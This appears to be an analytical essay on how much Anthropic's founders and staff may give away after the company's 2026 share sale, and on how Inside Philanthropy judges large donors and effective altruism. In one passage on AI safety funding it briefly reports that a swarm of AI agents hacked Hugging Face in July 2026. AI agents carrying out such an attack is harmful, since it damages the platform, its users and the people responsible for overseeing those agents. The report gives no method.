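Most of the dispute is about how quickly rich people give. In the lower estimate for Anthropic's founders and staff, Ransohoff assumes they will give away 10 percent of a pool of about $150 billion each year, or $15 billion. Nick Allardice, who runs GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, replied that the very rich give away only about 1.2 percent of their assets a year. At that rate, the same pool would produce $1.8 billion a year.

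| Share given each year | Giving from $150 billion | Origin of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 percent | $1.8 billion | Past giving by very rich families |
| 5 percent | $7.5 billion | Legal minimum for private foundations |
| 10 percent | $15 billion | Ransohoff's assumption |

Kavate defended the low rate by saying he could name virtually no major billionaires, except MacKenzie Scott and Chuck Feeney, who had consistently spent a tenth of their fortunes each year. *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026), a report by Geneva Global, quotes him calling them "practically unicorns". Geneva Global, which advises donors, agreed with Kavate and Allardice. It warned nonprofits against spending 18 months or more pursuing one AI donor while neglecting their existing donors.

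The 1.2 percent rate also has problems. Fortune (2026) gives the same number for families with more than $500 million in assets, and dates it to 2017. That average includes many families that never planned to give much away, whereas Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their equity.

That promise is the best argument for a higher rate. At the price in Anthropic's November 2026 share sale, 80 percent of the founders' equity was worth $112 billion, so all of it was worth $140 billion. If the founders gave away 1.2 percent of that a year, or about $1.7 billion, and the shares never rose, keeping the promise would take 67 years. At 10 percent, or $14 billion a year, it would take eight. To finish within a normal lifetime, a founder would have to give much faster than very rich families usually do, or leave much of the money in a will.

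Donors who expect AI to change the world soon also have a reason to give quickly. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, that AI wealth comes with a sense of "extreme peril" that should make its owners act sooner. But he also said that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe". In Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Callahan, IP's editor, described a change in habits that favours faster giving. He said technology founders came to see that they could give money away while still building their companies, instead of waiting for retirement.

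Part of the disagreement could come from what people count as giving. If an engineer puts $10 million of shares into a donor-advised fund in 2027, she has made a $10 million gift for tax purposes, but charities may not receive any of it for ten years. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* points out that the company holding such a fund earns fees on the balance and so has a reason to keep the money invested. Giving could reach Ransohoff's 10 percent on paper while charities receive closer to Allardice's 1.2 percent.

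Nicole Taylor is a useful person for IP to interview because her foundation manages charitable accounts for wealthy people in the region where many AI employees live. It distributed $1.5 billion in 2024 and works with more than 1,000 donors, according to Booth's *Nicole Taylor* (2025). She can see how newly rich people give, though her foundation would benefit if they opened accounts with it.

On the available evidence, 1.2 percent is probably too low for Anthropic's founders if they keep their word. Ten percent is probably too high for the next year or two, because almost nobody has sustained that rate and most of the staff can't sell their shares yet. Kavate was right to tell fundraisers not to build budgets on it. That advice went against IP's commercial interest, since a rush for the new money would help it sell profiles of the donors.

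### Anthropic's share sale and its 5 percent pledge

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Ransohoff's $150 billion pool now looks small, since the founders' equity alone was worth nearly that much, not counting shares owned by the company's 5,300 employees. But many of them cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so the sale has so far provided little evidence about how generous they will be.

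Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that an early Anthropic programme encouraged staff to give by matching their donations three to one, so a $1 million gift became $4 million. The company says about half of its employees take part in donation matching. That participation rate is better evidence of their willingness to give than a general average for rich families, although some might give less without the match.

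In October the company also pledged 5 percent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the sale price, to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Together with the founders' $112 billion, that comes to $187 billion, more than the OpenAI Foundation held at the end of 2025. As with the OpenAI Foundation, nearly all of this is stock in one company, so its value depends on that company's share price.

The fund will be harder to track than a foundation because Anthropic plans to set it up as a limited liability company that it wholly owns. Reporters will have to rely on what Anthropic discloses and on tax returns from any recipients that are charities. As a limited liability company, the fund could pay individuals directly as well as make grants to nonprofits. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

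The fund also may not be new money for AI safety. Anthropic said that much of its safety research would continue inside the company, and named AI's effects on jobs as one possible use for the fund. The founders and staff may have other priorities. Pollard found that global health and animal welfare charities were preparing for donations. One of them, GiveDirectly, had secured investment to supply more mobile phones to people who receive its payments.

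Even so, a small share of the new giving would change AI safety funding. If Anthropic's founders and staff gave only the sceptics' $1.8 billion a year and a fifth of it went to AI safety, the field would receive $360 million a year, nearly as much as Coefficient Giving's public AI safety grants in 2025. At Ransohoff's rate, a fifth would be $3 billion.

Much of this money would come from people whose wealth depends on a company that AI safety groups are supposed to scrutinise. The field's largest existing funders have faced the same problem. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient Giving's funding, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson told The New York Times that the couple had moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, but did not name the nonprofit.

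## How does Inside Philanthropy judge effective altruism and the power of large donors?

Inside Philanthropy's editor is progressive, though he often defends the rich donors he worries about. The publication has written less about effective altruism than its reputation as a progressive critic of the movement suggests, and much of that coverage was friendly.

### Callahan's argument about donor power

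Callahan set out his views in *The Givers*, published in April 2017. That September he defended the book in *Does Big Philanthropy Threaten Democracy?*, a written debate on IP with Sean Parnell of the Philanthropy Roundtable, a donors' association that opposes new restrictions on giving.

Callahan argues that as wealth in America has become more unequal, influence over public decisions has too. He calls this civic inequality, and he adds philanthropy to its familiar causes, campaign donations and lobbying. A billionaire can pay for the think tank that drafts a policy and the advocacy group that promotes it, and can deduct both gifts from taxable income. Callahan calls such people "super-citizen" donors.

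He thinks they have also changed nonprofits. The most influential groups used to have mass memberships, but many policy organisations now depend on a few rich funders and have no real public following. Much of the AI safety field fits that description.

But Callahan doesn't oppose large gifts. He told Parnell that the new donors often do good and that their energy was exciting to watch. One article summary on his IP author page presents Paul Allen as an example of the best of big philanthropy because he took risks. Another calls *Winners Take All*, a well-known attack on elite philanthropy, satisfying to read but "incomplete and distorted".

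His reforms were fairly modest. He wanted the government to enforce existing rules better, and the only big new regulation he proposed would limit the use of tax-deductible gifts for political goals. Donors could still promote their views, but without help from taxpayers. Parnell noted that he also wanted donors to disclose gifts for policy and advocacy work.

*Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the tax subsidy can reach 73 cents of every dollar an ultra-wealthy American gives, so a $10 million gift could cost the public as much as $7.3 million. The report, from the left-wing Institute for Policy Studies, is harsher than Callahan and describes philanthropy as part of how the very rich defend their wealth. The authors also drew on IP's work and thank IP for it.

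Parnell complained that the book never defined democracy, and Callahan admitted this. Parnell also disliked its demand for "vigilant oversight" of all powerful institutions, since churches and newspapers are powerful too. When Callahan replied that regulators already watch the media, Parnell answered that media regulations stop one company from dominating an industry, and that no donor dominates American charity. The Gates Foundation, the country's largest, gave American charities about $527 million in 2015, or 0.14 percent of the $373 billion that Americans donated. This is a good answer for charity as a whole but a poor one for AI safety, where Coefficient Giving supplies most of the known money.

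The practical problem with Callahan's tax proposal is that somebody must decide what counts as political. Parnell asked about a zoo whose displays explain how climate change will affect animals. AI governance grants raise the same difficulty. Open Philanthropy's grant to Georgetown, for example, paid for research meant to guide policymakers. Callahan offered no test for settling such cases, and Parnell had the stronger argument here.

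IP has continued to cover this theme. In 2026, Michael Kavate reported on billionaire influence at the Skoll World Forum, an annual meeting of social entrepreneurs and their funders.

### Two ways to judge a rich donor

IP also judges wealthy people by "relative generosity", the share of their wealth they have given away. According to a copy of Wikipedia's article about IP, the site is known for naming people who score poorly despite giving large sums. A donor worth $100 billion who has given $1 billion scores 1 percent, while one worth $1 billion who has given $200 million scores 20 percent. In a headline about the ratings, a newspaper asked whether Larry Page, Jerry Yang and Larry Ellison were "pulling their philanthropic weight".

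This measure is in tension with Callahan's worry in *The Givers* about the power of large donors. If Ellison gave away half his fortune, he would score much better but also have far more influence over public life. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who plan to give away nearly everything while they are alive, do well on generosity but are also a clear example of that power.

Callahan's answer seems to be taxation. In another article he argued that the country would be better off with higher taxes on the wealthy, stronger government and less reliance on charity, but he expected giving by the rich to become more important anyway. On that view, it makes sense to press billionaires to give more while trying to limit the influence their gifts can buy. Readers of IP still need to know which measure an article is using, because a donor who looks admirable by one can look dangerous by the other.

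### The case for letting donors choose

Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, defended donors' freedom to choose causes in his September 2026 interview with Semafor. He said philanthropy suits causes that have a strong ethical argument but lack majority support from voters and have no paying customers. Global health is his main example. A child in Malawi who needs a malaria net has no vote in American elections and little money to attract a company.

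AI safety was once such a cause. Berger recalled that people found it "really weird" when his organisation took it up about ten years ago. He said the reasoning was that a very large outcome deserved attention even if its probability was low. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI called in Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving had helped to start, as one of two main outside groups to analyse the breach. Berger said such expertise would clearly not exist without philanthropy.

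He is probably right, which is a strong argument for letting donors fund research that few others want, but a weaker one for letting them fund policy work. Berger also said that regulators could later hire the experts philanthropy had trained. Government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff, so they may welcome the help. But an unelected donor would then have influenced who writes the rules, which is Callahan's complaint.

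Donors also decide for themselves which causes count as neglected. *Billionaire philanthropy part 7*, a post shared on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the movement is committed in theory to following evidence, but a few donors control much of its money. What they find convincing strongly affects what gets funded.

A related criticism is that these donors neglect problems at home. Callahan has urged MacKenzie Scott to do more about economic and political inequality in America, and Semafor asked Berger why Coefficient Giving was not investing in a democracy that may be falling apart. Berger replied that it does spend money on the United States, whose flourishing matters to the whole world. He said it doesn't spend more partly because the problem is less neglected, since more civil society groups already work on it there than in other parts of the world.

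Neglect is only one of Coefficient Giving's three tests, however, and many organisations can work on a problem and still fail. His own AI programme also depends on American institutions, because research on safe AI will have less effect if Congress and federal agencies cannot act on it.

### What IP has written about effective altruism

IP took an early interest in the movement's main donors. Callahan (2013), *Meet Cari Tuna, the woman giving away Dustin Moskovitz's Facebook fortune*, appeared on September 12, 2013, several months before the date he gives for the site's launch. Inside Philanthropy's *Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna*, a profile in its guide to donors, neutrally describes their careers and the legal structure of their giving. The couple's foundation links to two later IP articles on its press page, Good Ventures' *In the News*, so it probably didn't find them hostile. IP's articles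 on Open Philanthropy's AI grants in 2016 and 2019 were approving.

Inside Philanthropy's coverage of Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, began gently. Michael Kavate interviewed him for *A Young Crypto-Billionaire’s Nascent Approach to Giving*, published on August 31, 2021. Bankman-Fried was 29, put his wealth at $15 billion and said he wanted to give most of it away. Kavate did ask whether the company's new foundation was public relations, since Bankman-Fried had earlier been sceptical of people who try to do good through their jobs while making money. The seven questions also covered how he chose grantees, when he planned to give and what journalists should mention besides the bean bag he slept on, but not how FTX made its money.

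FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Ten days after the filing, Inside Philanthropy published its fullest article on effective altruism, *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022), a staff writer's first-person analysis that makes several criticisms.

The best supported is that the movement relied on a few fortunes that existed mostly on paper. The FTX Future Fund had given more than $190 million since February 2022, and people had expected FTX to supply as much as 40 percent of that year's longtermist grants. Longtermism is the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present choices. The article warned the movement's leaders against announcing that donors had committed $46 billion, because some commitments never arrive. It reported that Moskovitz's fortune had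 also shrunk, from $21 billion to $12 billion in a year. (It called this a fall of 59 percent, but those figures give 43 percent.)

The article also argued that longtermism was too conjectural for ordinary givers, and that few people were likely to pay to prevent an AI takeover "that may or may not happen 500 years from now". This was unfair to AI safety funders, most of whom were worried about the coming decades. The Hugging Face attack came less than four years after the article, and a person can want protection against such attacks without having any view about the distant future.

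But the article was right that longtermist claims are hard to test. The philosopher William MacAskill, who made the case for longtermism in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), had admitted that expert data doesn't exist for many of these problems. A grant with a one in 1,000 chance of saving a million lives saves 1,000 on average, which would make it an excellent use of money. If the true chance is one in a million, it saves one on average. Nobody has data that could distinguish those two cases, so the decision depends on the funder's judgement.

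IP added that donors would naturally doubt longtermists' forecasts, since the longtermists had failed to see that their main funder was a fraud. This argument is weak because judging the risk of an engineered pandemic takes different evidence from auditing a private company, and IP's own interviewer had not spotted the problem at FTX either.

IP's last target was "earning to give", the idea that some people can do the most good by taking a highly paid job and donating much of their income. MacAskill had encouraged the young Bankman-Fried to follow it. IP called it "ethically dubious" and said it let the movement avoid the hard work of finding a broad base of donors. Bankman-Fried's fraud shows that a dishonest person can use the idea as a flattering explanation for getting rich, but it doesn't show that a software engineer is wrong to give away a third of her salary.

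Much of the article defended the older part of the movement, which gives to global health. IP criticised other journalists for overlooking the difference between this giving and longtermism. According to a 2021 estimate, global health still received 44 percent of effective altruist money, compared with 10 percent for AI. GiveWell directed $529 million to its recommended charities in 2021, more than double the previous year's total, and IP saw no sign that FTX's collapse would deter GiveWell's donors. IP advised the movement to do more of this work and spend less effort on what it called "questionable philosophical precepts".

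IP has published one substantial criticism of effective altruism, and it approved of the part of the movement that receives the most money. No IP article wholly about longtermism has been found, nor any guest essay on the movement. This is little evidence for calling IP an opponent of effective altruism.

Some conservatives dislike longtermism too. Two months before IP's article, the conservative Giving Review published an essay, which also appeared in Philanthropy Daily, describing longtermism as "effective altruism on steroids". The version at the Capital Research Center (2022) faults MacAskill's book for not applying its ideas to human dignity, ordered liberty or civic identity, all of which would be hard to measure. The essay criticizes the whole movement for caring too much about measurement, whereas IP thought longtermists had too little data.

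### Does IP judge all foundations the same way?

Conservatives regard Callahan as left-wing. Scott Walter (2026), who leads the Capital Research Center, called him a "left-wing activist" in written testimony to the House Ways and Means Committee. But Walter also called him knowledgeable and cited as evidence his statement that the ban on using tax-deductible gifts for election work was "a joke". Parnell "highly" recommended *The Givers* for its reporting, though he disputed its claim that a "cabal of wealthy donors" had forced out the University of Virginia's president, because the group was the university's governing board, appointed by the governor.

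Callahan also criticises liberal foundations. He told Hartmann that they give short grants for narrow projects and rely too much on social movements. In an essay discussed by The Nation (2025), he described these foundations as unwilling to challenge "the systems that spawned them". He faults them for using their power badly or timidly, whereas his complaint about billionaires is that they have too much power.

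Humanity AI is a good test of whether IP judges large donors consistently. Its founding members include Ford and MacArthur, which are large, private and unelected, and some of its grants pay for work on legislation. Callahan told Parnell that "power of every kind needs to be accompanied by vigilant oversight", and his proposed limits on tax-deductible political giving could affect Humanity AI's grants as well as Coefficient Giving's. Yet there is no sign that IP has questioned Humanity AI's right to influence AI policy in the way it has questioned the OpenAI Foundation's governance.

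Some of that difference is reasonable. The OpenAI Foundation shares most of its directors with a company whose products it is supposed to oversee, while Humanity AI's members don't sell AI models. Humanity AI also says it wants the public to have more say. But its member foundations choose the grants themselves, and the public cannot vote them out. IP hasn't asked the foundations who gave them this role, and it ought to.

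IP's business may affect its judgement more than its politics do. IP depends on fundraisers, so it has a reason to be polite to funders, which may help explain the mild questions for Bankman-Fried. Its dependence would also make it awkward for IP to challenge Ford or MacArthur, which support many nonprofits of the kind that subscribe.

Effective altruist funders are less useful to those subscribers. GiveWell recommends a short list of charities, and Coefficient Giving usually finds its own grantees, so most fundraisers have little chance with either. In a 2022 article, IP advised the movement to win over more donors and concentrate on present needs, which would appeal to fundraisers whether or not it was right. There is no evidence that this audience shaped the article, and IP has also given subscribers unwelcome advice, as when Kavate warned them not to expect too much from AI donors.
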